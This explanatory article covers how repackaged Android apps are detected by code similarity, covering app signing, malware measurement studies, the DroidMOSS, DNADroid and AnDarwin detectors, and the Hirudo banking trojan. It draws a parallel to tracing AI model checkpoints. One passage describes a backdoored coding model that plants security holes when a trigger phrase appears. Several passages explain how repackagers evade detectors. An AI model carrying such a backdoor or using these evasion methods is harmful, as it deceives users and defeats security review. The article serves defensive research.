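# Detecting repackaged Android apps by similarity, and what it suggests for checking AI model checkpoints

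## Repackaged apps and derived models: the basic terms

Repackaging an Android app means taking apart an app that someone else published, possibly changing it, and reassembling it under a new signature for others to install. Some repackagers swap the advertisements to collect the income themselves. Others remove the payment check from a paid app or add malware to a popular one. Research on detecting such copies began after a 2011 conference talk on reverse engineering Android apps. *Rebooting Research on Detecting Repackaged Android Apps* (Li, Bissyandé and Klein, 2018) found 57 papers on the subject up to the end of 2017.

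AI models raise a similar problem. Developers publish a trained model, other people publish modified versions of it, and a user who downloads one of these often has little evidence beyond the uploader's description of where it came from and what changed.

### What an app file contains

An APK (Android package) is the file a phone uses to install an app. It is a ZIP archive, according to Google's *Reduce your app size*, so anyone can open it with ordinary tools and look at the files inside. The parts that matter for repackaging are the program code, the resources, the manifest and the signature.

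The code is in a file called classes.dex. It consists of Dalvik bytecode, an intermediate language between the developer's source code and the instructions the phone's processor runs. Zhou points out in the 2013 doctoral thesis *Repackaged Smartphone Applications* that Java programs are easier to turn back into readable code than programs in native machine code. Most Android apps at that time were written in Java. The resources are the non-code parts that the app displays or plays, such as images, screen layouts, menus and sounds.

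The manifest is a configuration file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Components are the entry points through which the user or the system can start part of the app, such as a screen or a background service. According to Google's *Application fundamentals*, Android never runs a screen or background service that the manifest leaves out. Broadcast receivers, the components that respond to system events such as a low battery, are an exception because code can register them while the app runs. Someone who adds a background service to a copied app therefore has to edit the manifest as well as the code. They also have to edit the manifest if the added code needs a permission that the original didn't request, such as access to the phone's location.

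### What a signature proves

Android only installs signed apps. To sign an app, the developer uses a private key, which they keep secret, to compute a signature over the contents of the APK. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The APK includes a certificate that contains the public key and a few details about its owner.

At installation, the phone checks the signature against the certificate inside the same APK, without checking with any outside authority whose certificate it is. The Android Open Source Project's documentation states that developers can generate their own certificates "without external assistance or permission". Developers also enter the owner's name themselves. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not who that person is or whether they wrote the app.

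The check does catch tampering that leaves the old signature in place. Since Android 7.0, the system has supported a signing scheme that computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) over the whole file except the block that holds the signature, so altering even the ZIP metadata invalidates the signature. Deleting the newer signature and relying on the older kind doesn't work either, because the older signature contains a note that a newer one should be present. But a repackager can discard the original developer's signature, generate a new key and sign the altered file with that. The new certificate and signature match each other, so the phone installs the copy.

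People who already have the original app get some protection. According to Google's *Sign your app*, a phone installs an update only if its certificate matches the existing version's. A copy with a different certificate therefore can't overwrite the original, but it can be installed alongside the original under another package name (the identifier Android uses to tell apps apart), or on a phone that never had the original.

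Since the repackager can't sign with the original key, a changed certificate is a useful clue. *AndroZoo++* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2017), which describes a research collection of more than five million apps, notes that researchers repeatedly use certificates to pick out repackaged apps. The clue has become less reliable since then. Google Play requires that Google hold the signing key for apps created since August 2021, and by default Google also generates it. A developer who offers the same app in another store signs that version separately, perhaps with a different key, so two genuine copies of one app can have different certificates.

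Google recently began linking signing keys to developers' identities through its developer verification programme. A developer proves their identity and registers each package name with the fingerprint of a signing certificate. If the package name is already in use, the developer must also sign an APK with the private key and upload it, according to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*. Where several developers use the same name, Google gives priority to the one whose key accounts for more than half of known installs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the check began on 30 September 2026 at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and that Google will start extending it to every country in January 2027.

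This makes anonymous copying harder, but experienced users will still be able to install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow". Google intends verification to confirm who the developer is, not to review the app's content, according to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer*. A repackager who registers under their own name and uses a new package name could presumably still distribute a copy.

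### How someone repackages an app

In outline, the work goes like this:

1. The repackager downloads the original APK and unzips it.
2. A disassembler, such as the widely used Baksmali, turns the bytecode into text that a person can read and edit.
3. The repackager changes whatever they want to change. This may be a line of code, an image, the account that receives advertising income, or a whole new block of code with the manifest entries it needs.
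4. Build tools turn the text back into bytecode and zip the files into a new APK.
5. The repackager signs the new APK with their own key and uploads it to an app market, often a different one from the market that carries the original.

A repackager can re-sign an app without changing its code. The new signature still changes the file's checksum, so comparing checksums can confirm that two files are identical but can't distinguish a re-signed copy from an unrelated app.

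When somebody other than its developer adds code to an app, Zhou calls the original app the carrier and the added code the rider. Typical riders are malicious payloads and advertising libraries, which are ready-made code for displaying ads. Users install the app for the carrier, which still works as the game or messaging tool they wanted.

### Repackaging, cloning, plagiarism and piggybacking

Researchers have used several terms for this kind of copying, which Li and colleagues distinguish. Repackaging is the technical process described above. In practice, they count two apps as a repackaging pair if the apps share at least 80% of their code and different developers signed them. Cloning is a broader term for building software by reverse engineering another program, or by rewriting it from its documentation or from experience of using it, so a clone need not contain any of the original's files.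 On Android the distinction matters little, because repackaging is by far the easiest way to make a clone.

Plagiarism refers to the wrong done to the original developer. The same copying can be plagiarism or legitimate reuse, depending on whether the copier had the right to do it, and comparing files can't show whether they did. Li and colleagues define piggybacking as repackaging a harmless app to include a malicious payload, so many repackaged apps aren't piggybacked.

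Zhou uses "piggybacked" more loosely, for any app with a rider, even if the rider is only an advertising library. This affects comparisons between published counts, since a rate of piggybacking in Zhou's sense will include copies that Li and colleagues would leave out.

Li and colleagues use the term "camouflage" for a special form of piggybacking in which a malware writer keeps the look of a well-known app but replaces its main functions with malicious code. If the writer replaces enough of the code, a code similarity test may fail to match the fake to the original, even though the two look the same to a user.

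### Why people do it

Zhou found that advertising was the most common motive for repackaging among apps from third-party markets. Many free apps earn money by showing ads, and the advertising network needs to know which developer to pay. A repackager can replace the existing ads with their own, or insert new ones, and collect income from an app someone else built.

To repackage a paid app, a copier may only need to remove the licence check, a feature Google offers developers that checks with a server whether the user obtained the app properly. Zhou notes that open-source tools for cracking such protections were already available in 2013. Ustwo Games reported that only 5% of Android installations of its puzzle game Monument Valley were paid for, and Li and colleagues add that copies from various supposed authors appeared in the same market. The 5% figure gives some idea of what a developer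 can lose, though it doesn't isolate repackaging, since people can also share an unmodified file.

Malware writers can reach an audience by attaching a payload to a popular app instead of building one people want. Repackaged apps made up 86% of the samples in the Android Malware Genome Project, an early collection of Android malware. Li and colleagues also cite an attack on South Korean banking apps in which researchers showed that a repackaged app could redirect money transfers without first obtaining the sender's bank details.

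Some people repackage apps for good reasons. Aurasium, a security tool, rebuilds an app with extra code that intercepts its interactions with the operating system, so users can enforce their own rules on it. ADAM, a testing tool, makes altered versions of known malware to test whether anti-virus products still detect them.

### The corresponding terms for AI models

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved file of these weights. Developers publish a checkpoint when they release a model for other people to run and modify.

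The base model is the model that someone starts from, and a fine-tune is the version they obtain by training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A fine-tune can serve as the base for another fine-tune, so a checkpoint may have a long ancestry. If the suspect and its base have the same layout, one can subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

The weight difference between two checkpoints is the result of subtracting one's weights from the other's. After light fine-tuning, most entries in the difference between the original and fine-tuned models are small compared with the weights themselves. Between two models that different teams trained from scratch, the difference is large everywhere, even if both use the same architecture (the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit). A lineage test is any test of whether one checkpoint derives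 from another, whether or not it uses the weight difference.

Two common operations complicate the comparison. A quantised model stores each weight with fewer bits, so that it takes up less memory. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number only 16, so going from one to the other rounds almost every weight, although the model usually behaves much as it did before. A merged model combines the weights of two or more checkpoints. The simplest way is a weighted average,

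W(merged) = αW(A) + (1 − α)W(B),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The result has two parents, and "which base does it come from?" may have more than one correct answer.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has put in a model, and the trigger is the input that switches it on. For example, a coding model might write sound code unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case it leaves a security hole. Someone who tests the model without knowing the phrase will probably see nothing wrong.

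The base model roughly corresponds to the carrier. The rider has a less exact counterpart, because an analyst can often find an app's added code in one place and read it, while fine-tuning can spread a change across billions of weights that have no meaning individually.

### Derivation and harm

The first question about a suspicious app or checkpoint is whether it derives from the original. If it does, a separate question is what the copier added or changed, and whether that is harmful.

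Suppose a developer publishes a birdwatching app with menus in English. A volunteer unpacks it, translates the menus into Welsh, rebuilds the app, signs it with a new key and puts it in a small app market. The new app has the same bytecode as the original but a different certificate, so it is a repackaged copy. The volunteer added only translated text, which can't harm the user.

According to Li, Gao and colleagues, many apps on F-Droid, a repository of free and open-source software, are modified versions of apps that their developers released elsewhere, and the changes often concern advertising. A detector that checked only for shared code and a changed certificate would flag any of these versions signed with a new certificate.

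A similarity score doesn't show whether the person who repackaged an app was a volunteer or a malware writer. Suppose someone adds 50 methods, called the rider, to an app that has 10,000 (methods are the named blocks into which programmers divide code). The original methods make up 99.5% of the copy's methods, and the score would be the same whether the new ones stole passwords or drew a calendar. To judge whether the copy is harmful, someone has to isolate the rider and work out what it does.

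A high similarity score isn't enough to show that one app was derived from another. Two unrelated apps can look alike because both include the same large advertising library. Similarity is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which app came first. Li and colleagues note that researchers often use the date in the bytecode file to decide this, but that a malware writer can fake the date.

Derivation is even weaker grounds for suspicion with models than with apps, because many developers release checkpoints so that others can fine-tune them. It may be more worrying if a checkpoint described as derived from a well-known base turns out not to be. The false description could be a mistake or a deliberate deception, and it would not show whether the model contains a backdoor.

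## The Android Malware Genome Project: how much malware was repackaged

The 86% figure for repackaged malware comes from a collection that Yajin Zhou (not the Zhou who wrote the 2013 thesis) and Xuxian Jiang assembled at North Carolina State University. *Dissecting Android Malware* (2012) describes 1,260 samples from 49 families, where a family is a group of samples that antivirus companies and researchers track under one name. The families were discovered between August 2010, when the first Android malware appeared, and October 2011. Files with different contents counted as separate samples.

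### How Zhou and Jiang counted

The Android Malware Genome Project examined its 1,260 samples by hand. If the official Android market had a free app with the same package name, the researchers downloaded it and compared the two. The difference was typically the malicious payload. If they couldn't get the original, they disassembled the sample and counted it as repackaged if they judged that the payload wasn't a natural part of what the app was for. They classified 1,083 samples, or 86.0%, as repackaged.

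The second method is weaker because it doesn't compare the app with an original. Suppose a malware writer builds a puzzle game from scratch as cover for code that sends text messages. The payload has nothing to do with puzzles, so this method counts the game as repackaged, although nobody copied anything. The 86% figure combines results from both methods, so it may be somewhat too high.

The repackagers chose paid apps, popular games, utilities and pornographic apps. One repackager used a security tool that Google had released to remove the earlier malware DroidDream from infected phones. Repackagers often gave the payload an official-looking name. In the first version of DroidKungFu, one of the largest families, the added code was called com.google.ssearch, as if it were Google's search module.

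Just over a third of the samples (36.7%) contained exploits for taking full control of the phone, and 45.3% could send text messages or make calls without the user noticing. Zhou and Jiang ran four mobile antivirus products on the collection in November 2011. The best detected 79.6% of the samples and the worst 20.2%. They concluded that app markets needed to look for repackaged apps.

### A few families made up most of the samples

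DroidKungFu and its variants accounted for 473 samples (37.5%) and the AnserverBot family for 187 (14.8%), together more than half of the collection. Only 25 of the 49 families used repackaging. Standalone apps, mostly spyware, also appeared in 25 families. The two counts add up to 50 because GoldDream used both approaches.

Without DroidKungFu and AnserverBot, 600 samples remain, of which at least 423 (about 70%) were repackaged. Counting each family once gives 51%. Repackaging was common in 2010 and 2011 by all of these measures, but the 86% is a share of files, and one group of malware writers can produce hundreds of them.

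Repackaging makes it particularly easy to produce many samples from one payload, because someone can attach it to one popular app after another. The repackaging families had about 43 samples each on average, while the standalone families had about seven. Counting samples therefore tends to give repackaging more weight than counting the separate efforts behind them would.

### The share of repackaged apps that are malicious

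An app market also can't infer from the 86% alone how likely a repackaged app is to be malicious, because that depends on how many harmless copies there are.

Suppose a market has 100,000 apps, of which 1,000 are malicious and 10,000 are repackaged. If 860 of the malicious apps are repackaged, 86% of the malware is repackaged, but only 8.6% of the repackaged apps are malicious. In general,

P(malicious | repackaged) = P(repackaged | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(repackaged),

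where the vertical bar means "given that the app is". The Genome collection contained only malware, so it can't supply the last two terms.

*Beyond Google Play* (2018) compared more than six million apps from Google Play and 16 Chinese markets. It counted an app as malware if at least ten antivirus engines flagged it, which was true of 2.09% of Google Play's apps. It also found that 17.82% of Google Play's apps were code clones, meaning that their code closely matched that of an app with a different package name and a different developer's signature. Even if every malicious app on Google Play had been a clone, less than 12% of the clones would have been malicious.

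This calculation doesn't help much with PC Online, a Chinese market where 24% of apps were malware and 23% were code clones, because the two groups could have overlapped almost completely or hardly at all. The share of copies that are malicious may therefore vary a lot between markets.

A repackaged app that is harmless to users can still harm the original developer. Li and colleagues mention that large-scale plagiarism led to the shutdown of several unofficial markets.

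### Update attacks

Most repackagers in the Genome collection put the whole payload inside the copied app, where an analyst could find it. In an update attack, the app contains only a component that fetches or installs the payload later. Zhou and Jiang found four families that did this, in three different ways:

- Some BaseBridge variants showed the user a message saying that a new version was available. The "new version" was a second app hidden among the first app's resource files, and it contained the payload. The user had to agree to install it.
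- DroidKungFuUpdate also offered the user a new version, but downloaded it from the internet. The download turned out to be DroidKungFu3, the largest family in the collection.
- Plankton and AnserverBot replaced parts of the running app instead of the whole app, so they didn't need the user's approval. Plankton fetched a file of code from a server. AnserverBot read an encrypted entry on a public blog, which contained the new payload.

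A repackaged app that uses an update attack can resemble the original even more closely than one with a full payload, because the repackager has added less to it. A similarity test should therefore still be able to show that one app derives from the other. It is harder to tell whether the added code is malicious, because an analyst who isolates it will find only a downloader, and many legitimate apps also download updates.

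When someone checks the app, the payload may not exist yet or may already be gone. Wei, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Ground Truth Analysis of Current Android Malware*, report that the servers had sometimes gone offline by the time they studied a sample. In those cases they had to infer the payload's purpose from how the app would have used it. For example, an app that asked the user to install a "crucial update" was probably trying to trick them into installing malware.

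Later malware more often used code from outside the main program. Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini (2018), in *Eight Years of Rider Measurement in the Android Malware Ecosystem*, tracked a standard Android function for loading extra code while an app runs. By 2017, it appeared in the shared code of about 70% of active malware families. Inspecting the main program file was therefore less likely to reveal everything an app could do. The function can also load code already inside the APK, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how many families used update attacks.

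### Whether the share held

Wei and colleagues built a larger collection, the Android Malware Dataset, from malware discovered between 2010 and 2016. They started with about 1.46 million apps and kept an app only if at least half of the antivirus products flagged it and one family name clearly dominated their labels. This left 24,650 samples in 71 families. They used software to divide the families into 135 varieties, each with its own version of the payload, and then studied up to three samples of each variety by hand.

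The study found that only 7% of the samples were repackaged. Another 35% were standalone malware, and the other 58% carried their payload in a library, usually an advertising kit. It counted these samples separately because the app's own developer may have included the library without knowing what it did. One aggressive advertising kit, Airpush, accounted for 7,843 samples, almost a third of the dataset.

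Much of the fall from 86% to 7% comes from the advertising kits. Without the library cases, about 18% of the remaining samples were repackaged. Counting by family reduces the difference further, since repackaging appeared in 24 of the 71 families (34%), compared with 51% in the Genome collection.

| What is counted | Genome collection | Android Malware Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Repackaged share of samples | 86% | 7% |
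| Repackaged share of samples, without library cases | not reported | about 18% |
| Share of families that used repackaging | 51% | 34% |

Wei and colleagues also report yearly figures, in which repackaging became more common among new varieties until 2012, after which standalone malware took over. They suggest that better detection of repackaged apps made the technique less attractive, and that malware writers had become skilled enough to build convincing apps themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them.

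*Beyond Google Play* found that 38.3% of its malicious apps were also clones of other developers' apps, a figure between the other two. It may be higher than the 7% partly because the two studies treat advertising kits differently. If someone copied a game and added Airpush, a clone detector could count the result as repackaged, while Wei and colleagues put all Airpush samples in the library group. The study may also have missed some repackaged malware, because a clone detector can only recognise a copy if the original, or another copy of it, is in the collection.

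Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini analysed the largest of these collections, 1.28 million malicious apps from 2010 to 2017, but they were studying what riders do and didn't measure how many of the apps had one. They assumed that malware writers attach the same rider to many different carriers, so they identified the rider by keeping only the methods that appeared in at least 90% of a family's samples. Of the 155.7 million methods they extracted, they classified about 1.3 million, or less than 1%, as rider methods.

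This procedure can't reliably distinguish repackaged from standalone malware. If nearly all the methods in a family are the same, the family may be standalone, or its writers may have used the same carrier each time. Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini left out 25 families, with 542 samples, for this reason. The remaining samples may still include standalone malware, because a standalone family whose writers kept changing the code would have stayed in the study.

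The repackaged share of malware was below 86% in both later collections where it was measured. It's harder to say how far it fell, because the studies defined both malware and repackaging differently. Wei and colleagues still described repackaging as a frequent way to distribute malware, although it was no longer the main one.

### Hirudo and the replacement of banking apps

Criminals who want access to a bank account have a particular reason to modify a genuine banking app, because the victim already trusts it and it can connect to the bank. Bankun, a malware family from 2013, looked for Korean banking apps on a phone and tried to replace them with fakes. The fakes looked the same, but Wei and colleagues classed Bankun as standalone malware.

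More recent campaigns use the banks' own code. Group-IB's *Turning Apps into Gold* describes modified versions of 27 banking apps that kept their normal functions. The security company began detecting them in October 2024 and attributes them to a criminal group it calls GoldFactory. It identified more than 300 samples and about 2,200 infections in Indonesia. About 63% of the modified apps were for the Indonesian market, according to The Hacker News (2025).

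In October 2026 another security company, ThreatFabric, described a similar technique in its report *Hirudo*. The malware is a new remote access trojan, a program that lets criminals watch and control someone else's phone. A working shopping or video app shows the user a fake update message and installs the trojan as a second app. If the trojan finds one of eight Indonesian banking apps, it opens Android's uninstaller for the genuine app, downloads a modified copy and tries to install that instead.

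The trojan has to remove the genuine app first because the copy has the same package name and version but is signed with a publicly available Android test key instead of the bank's key.

ThreatFabric took apart one of the modified apps and found that the bank's code was almost untouched. The attackers had added a single line, along with a component that intercepts the app's security checks and supplies false answers. When the app checks its own signature, for instance, it receives the bank's genuine certificate. The component also hides that other software is controlling the phone and removes the protection against screen capture, so the criminals can watch while the bank's app runs as usual.

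Comparing program code should easily match such a copy to the original, and comparing the two certificates from outside the app would show that they differ. But the trojan delivers the copy straight to the phone, so a market that scans the apps developers upload would never encounter it.

The attack can also fail if the victim refuses to uninstall the genuine app or to authorise the new one. TecnoAndroid's *Hirudo, il malware Android che sostituisce le app delle banche* adds that the malware uses leaked credentials to make the phone appear trustworthy, and that Google lists two of the certificates involved as compromised. A bank whose servers check for revoked certificates can therefore detect the forgery. ThreatFabric found thousands of stolen credentials on an unprotected server belonging to the operators, but the number of victims is unknown.

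## DroidMOSS, DNADroid and AnDarwin: comparing program code

To find repackaged apps among its uploads, a market has to compare each upload with many other apps. Repackagers usually leave most of the program code unchanged, so researchers began by comparing code. They treated two apps as an original and a copy if the code was similar and the signing keys were different. DroidMOSS (2012), DNADroid (2012) and AnDarwin (2013) all work this way, but they differ in how much a repackager has to change to avoid detection and in how many apps they can compare in a reasonable time.

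### How DroidMOSS makes a fingerprint

DroidMOSS compares apps from third-party markets with apps from Google's official market, which Zhou assumes to be the originals. It disassembles each app and lists its instructions in order. An instruction consists of an opcode, which specifies the operation (such as adding two numbers), and usually operands, which specify what the operation applies to. DroidMOSS keeps only the opcodes, because a repackager can easily change a name or a web address in the operands without breaking the app. It also removes the code of common advertising libraries.

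The remaining list can contain hundreds of thousands of opcodes. An ordinary hash of the whole list wouldn't show that two apps are similar, because changing a single opcode would produce a completely different hash. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other, measures similarity better, but the usual way to calculate it fills in a table with a cell for every pair of positions in the two lists. For two apps with 200,000 opcodes each, that is 40 billion cells.

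DroidMOSS therefore uses a technique called fuzzy hashing to shorten the lists before it compares them:

1. A small window moves along the list one step at a time, and the program calculates a hash of the window's contents at each step.
2. Whenever this hash equals a fixed number, called the reset point, the program ends the current piece of the list and starts a new one.
3. The program hashes each piece separately and joins the results, in order, to make the app's fingerprint.

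The boundaries between pieces depend on the code around them, so an extra opcode usually changes the hash of only one piece. If it falls inside the window that ended a piece, that boundary disappears and two pieces merge. In both cases the later pieces stay the same. If the program instead cut the list after every 1,000 opcodes, one extra opcode near the start would shift all the later boundaries and change all the later hashes.

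DroidMOSS then calculates the edit distance between the two fingerprints and converts it into a score:

similarity = [1 − distance / max(length₁, length₂)] × 100

DroidMOSS reports an app as repackaged if its similarity score with an official app is above 70 and the two apps have different signing keys. Zhou chose 70 after experiments, to balance false alarms against missed copies.

Suppose an app has ten pieces and each piece's hash is a single letter, so the fingerprint is ABCDEFGHIJ. A repackager inserts a payload in the middle of the fourth piece. The payload contains two boundaries, so three new pieces replace D and the fingerprint becomes ABCXYZEFGHIJ. Turning one fingerprint into the other takes three edits (change D to X, then insert Y and Z), and the longer fingerprint has 12 letters. The score is (1 − 3/12) × 100 = 75, which is high enough for DroidMOSS to report the copy.

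If the payload were one piece longer, the score would be (1 − 4/13) × 100, or about 69, and DroidMOSS would miss the copy even though nine of the original ten pieces are still there. In general, a repackager can bring the score below 70 by adding code equal to a little over 43% of the original.

A repackager can escape detection more easily by inserting one useless instruction into every piece, which changes every letter of the fingerprint and lowers the score to about zero. Zhou accepts that more advanced techniques could defeat DroidMOSS but found no sign that repackagers were using them at the time.

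### Repackaged apps in six markets

In the first week of March 2011, Zhou collected 22,906 apps from six third-party markets, two each in the United States, China and Eastern Europe, and 68,187 apps from the official market. Zhou then picked 200 apps at random from each third-party market and compared all 1,200 with every official app. This took almost 82 million comparisons.

Depending on the market, 5% to 13% of the apps were repackaged. Zhou examined every reported app by hand and found false positive rates of 7.1% to 13.3%. Another 13% to 30% of the apps were redistributed official apps. PiggyApp, Zhou's later system for finding injected code, gave a lower range of 0.97% to 2.7%, but it counted only piggybacked apps.

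A sample of 200 apps is small for comparing markets. At a share of 5%, or ten apps, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and at 13% it is almost five. The study is stronger evidence that repackaging was common in third-party markets than that its rate differed between them.

DroidMOSS would also have missed copies with large payloads and any copy whose original wasn't among the 68,187 official apps. Some of the apps it reported as copies may have been the originals. If someone copied an app from a Chinese market and uploaded it to the official one, DroidMOSS would report the Chinese original as the copy.

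### How DNADroid compares dependence graphs

Crussell, Gibler and Chen, in *Attack of the Clones* (2012), expected repackagers to start disguising copied code. They argued that any comparison of instruction sequences would be easy to defeat, and built DNADroid to compare how the statements in a method depend on each other.

A program dependence graph represents one method. Each node is a statement, and an edge connects two statements if one depends on the other. Consider a method with four statements:

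1. Read the price.
2. Read the quantity.
3. Multiply the price by the quantity to get the total.
4. Display the total.

Statement 3 uses the results of statements 1 and 2, and statement 4 uses the result of statement 3, so the graph has three edges. Swapping statements 1 and 2 changes the instruction sequence but not the graph, and renaming the variables doesn't change the graph either. If a repackager adds a statement that records the date, the graph gains a node but still contains the original four nodes and three edges.

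These are data dependencies. DNADroid leaves out control dependencies, where one statement determines whether another runs, so that the comparison is harder to disrupt.

DNADroid finds copied methods by testing for subgraph isomorphism. It tries to pair every node in one graph with a node of the same type in the other, so that the edges match too. This problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The test is usually manageable here because most methods are short and the node types limit the possible pairs. A multiplication, for example, can only match another multiplication or a similar operation.

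DNADroid also uses three filters that together cut the number of possible comparisons by 90%. It removes known library code, ignores graphs with fewer than ten nodes, and skips pairs of methods whose mix of statement types differs too much. Only the last filter could discard real matches, so Crussell and colleagues repeated 250 app comparisons without it and found that the scores hardly changed.

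DNADroid gives each pair of apps two scores. The score for app A is the share of its code that also appears in app B:

sim_A(B) = Σ|m(f)| / Σ|f|

Here f stands for each of A's methods in turn, |f| is the number of nodes in its graph, and |m(f)| is the number of nodes in its best match in B. The score for B uses the same formula with A and B swapped. DNADroid reports a clone if the larger of the two scores is at least 70% and the signing keys differ.

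Using the larger score lets DNADroid detect copies with large payloads. Suppose the original has 1,000 nodes, and a copy contains 950 of them plus 2,000 added nodes. Only 32% of the copy matches the original, but 95% of the original matches the copy, so DNADroid reports the pair. The repackager can't reduce the 95% by adding more code, because the original is already published.

### What DNADroid found

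Crussell and colleagues collected 75,000 free apps from 13 markets. They used a search engine to find pairs of apps with similar names, descriptions and other details, because a repackager wants a copy to appear in the same searches as the original. DNADroid compared 9,400 of these pairs, chosen at random, and identified 191 as clones. These 191 pairs formed 141 groups of related apps, so at least 141 apps had been copied, one of them several times.

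The researchers compared screenshots of each pair, or ran the apps if the opening screens looked different, and concluded that all 191 pairs were clones. This is a strong result, but the search had already selected apps with similar descriptions, and DNADroid might raise more false alarms on apps chosen at random. The 191 pairs also don't show how common cloning was, because the researchers looked where they expected to find it.

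In 91 of the 141 groups, the copy and the original had different libraries, and the advertising library had changed in every case. This fits Zhou's finding that advertising income was the main motive. Another 30 pairs matched completely in both directions. The few the researchers examined by hand were translations, like the Welsh birdwatching app described earlier. DNADroid also found 98.57% of a Chinese video player's code in HippoSMS, malware with the same package name.

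The researchers also ran Androguard, a tool that compares code by hashing or compression, on the same 191 pairs. It missed 18% of them, mostly because it crashed on 24 pairs, and it gave very low scores to only ten. The test couldn't show whether Androguard would have found clones that DNADroid missed.

DNADroid doesn't determine which app is the original. For six versions of the app Quick Settings, signed with three different developers' keys, the researchers used version numbers and similarity scores to infer who had probably copied whom. For one developer, they couldn't tell which of the other two was the source.

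Some copies had no original in the collection because the researchers had only downloaded free apps. They found 310 apps with traces of AntiLVL, a tool that removes the licence check from paid apps. It leaves a recognisable file or a mention in the signature records, so the researchers could find these copies without a similarity score. AntiLVL also supplies the original's signature when a modified app checks its own, much as the Hirudo attackers did with banking apps 14 years later.

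### The cost of comparing every pair

DNADroid ran on one server and three desktop computers and compared an average of 0.71 pairs of apps per minute. At that rate, 9,400 pairs take about nine days. All 75,000 apps form 2.8 billion pairs, since n apps form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing all of these pairs would take about 7,500 years, or more than seven years with a thousand times as many computers.

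DNADroid was practical because it compared code only between apps with similar descriptions, but this also meant repackagers could avoid detection. A copy with a new name and a description in another language might never reach the code comparison. Crussell and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such a copy would probably attract fewer users.

The same team, Crussell, Gibler and Chen, removed the need for this search in *AnDarwin* (2013). They tested it on 265,359 apps from 17 markets. These apps form about 35 billion pairs.

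### How AnDarwin avoids most comparisons

AnDarwin starts with the same kind of dependence graph as DNADroid. It splits each graph into its unconnected parts and ignores those with fewer than ten nodes. It then counts the statements of each type in each remaining part and stores the counts as a vector, a list of 20 numbers. For example, a part with eight arithmetic operations and four method calls has an 8, a 4 and 18 zeros.

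Comparing two vectors is much faster than matching two graphs, but the collection contained 4.8 million distinct vectors, far too many to compare in pairs. AnDarwin therefore groups them with locality-sensitive hashing, which is likely to give similar vectors the same value, whereas an ordinary hash function would give them completely different ones. It works much like rounding every count to the nearest five, which often makes slightly different vectors identical. The program then only needs to look for neighbours among vectors with the same value. Two neighbours can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the method uses many hash functions.

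AnDarwin treats each group of similar vectors as a "feature" and represents an app as the set of features it contains. It measures the similarity of two apps with the Jaccard index, the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two apps share 90 features and each has ten that the other lacks, the index is 90/110, or about 0.82, which is above AnDarwin's threshold of 0.5.

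AnDarwin estimates the index with MinHash rather than calculating it for every pair of apps. MinHash in effect shuffles the list of all features and notes the first one on the shuffled list that each app contains. The probability that two apps have the same first feature equals their Jaccard index, so the two apps above would match on about 82 of 100 shuffles, while unrelated apps would rarely match. The results of the shuffles form a short signature for each app, and locality-sensitive hashing can group similar signatures as it did with the vectors.

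This takes time roughly proportional to N log N, where N is the number of apps, while the number of pairs grows with N². Doubling the number of apps therefore slightly more than doubles the time, whereas comparing every pair would take about four times as long.

AnDarwin merges similar pairs of apps into clusters, so apps with little in common can end up in the same cluster. This can happen to A and D, for example, if A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D.

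A large payload also lowers the Jaccard index, because the added code increases the number of features that appear in either app. AnDarwin therefore runs a separate search for partial similarity. It looks for groups of features that appear in the same set of apps, so it can find a shared block of code no matter how different the rest of the apps are.

### AnDarwin's results

Crussell and colleagues report that AnDarwin finished in ten hours. That excludes the 4.47 days that a large server spent building graphs and extracting vectors, so the whole run took almost five days. Each app needs this preparation only once, and a market could spread the work across several servers.

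AnDarwin placed 150,846 apps, more than half of the collection, in 28,495 clusters of similar apps. The researchers used both the signing key and the developer's market account to identify each app's owner, and found that 4,295 of the clusters contained apps from more than one owner. They concluded that at least 4,295 apps had been cloned.

They also counted 36,106 "rebranded" apps, defined as at least 25 apps from the same owner in a single cluster. One cluster contained weather apps for different cities, and another had 109 mobile banking apps. Two of the banking apps had a different signing key from the other 107, so a detector that compared only code and keys might have reported them as clones. The researchers don't say whether the two apps were clones.

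To measure AnDarwin's accuracy, the team used DNADroid to check 25,434 pairs from 6,000 clusters, which took 83 hours. They counted a cluster as correct if at least 70% of its checked pairs had a DNADroid score above 50%. By this standard, 3.72% of the clusters were false positives. DNADroid isn't a fully independent check, because it comes from the same team and uses the same kind of graph. The 50% cut-off was also lower than the 70% score they had used to identify clones in 2012. They didn't estimate how many clones AnDarwin missed, because nobody knew the total, and they didn't measure the accuracy of its search for partial similarity.

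Crussell and colleagues also used the clusters to look for malware by picking out the few apps in a cluster that requested many more permissions than the others. They found 608 such apps. Antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal identified 243 as malware, including 169 that VirusTotal had never received before.

A repackager can still defeat AnDarwin by changing the graphs. They can add useless code that joins two unconnected parts of a method, which changes the vector, or split a method into parts with fewer than ten nodes, which AnDarwin ignores. Crussell and colleagues argue that such changes would be hard to automate without breaking the app, but they didn't test AnDarwin on deliberately disguised copies.

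Crussell and colleagues are less worried about accidental matches. After AnDarwin removes library code, an app has 148 features on average, so two average apps need to share about 100 to pass the threshold. Even if each match had a 95% chance of happening by accident, the chance of 100 such accidents would be less than 1%. This assumes the matches are independent, which the researchers think is true once library code is gone. If some library code remains, one shared library can produce dozens of matches at once.

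### Why shared libraries mislead code comparison

Android developers include libraries for advertising, games, social networking and other purposes, and these become part of the APK. In *An Investigation into the Use of Common Libraries in Android Apps*, Li, Bissyandé and colleagues (2015) measured how much of each app in a random sample of 10,000 came from 1,113 common libraries. The libraries made up 41% of the median app's size, and at least half of the app's size in 43% of the sample.

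Two unrelated apps can therefore have very similar code. Li and colleagues give the example of two apps that shared 86% of their code, which was above the 80% threshold they used to identify piggybacked apps. When they removed the common libraries, the similarity fell to 0%.

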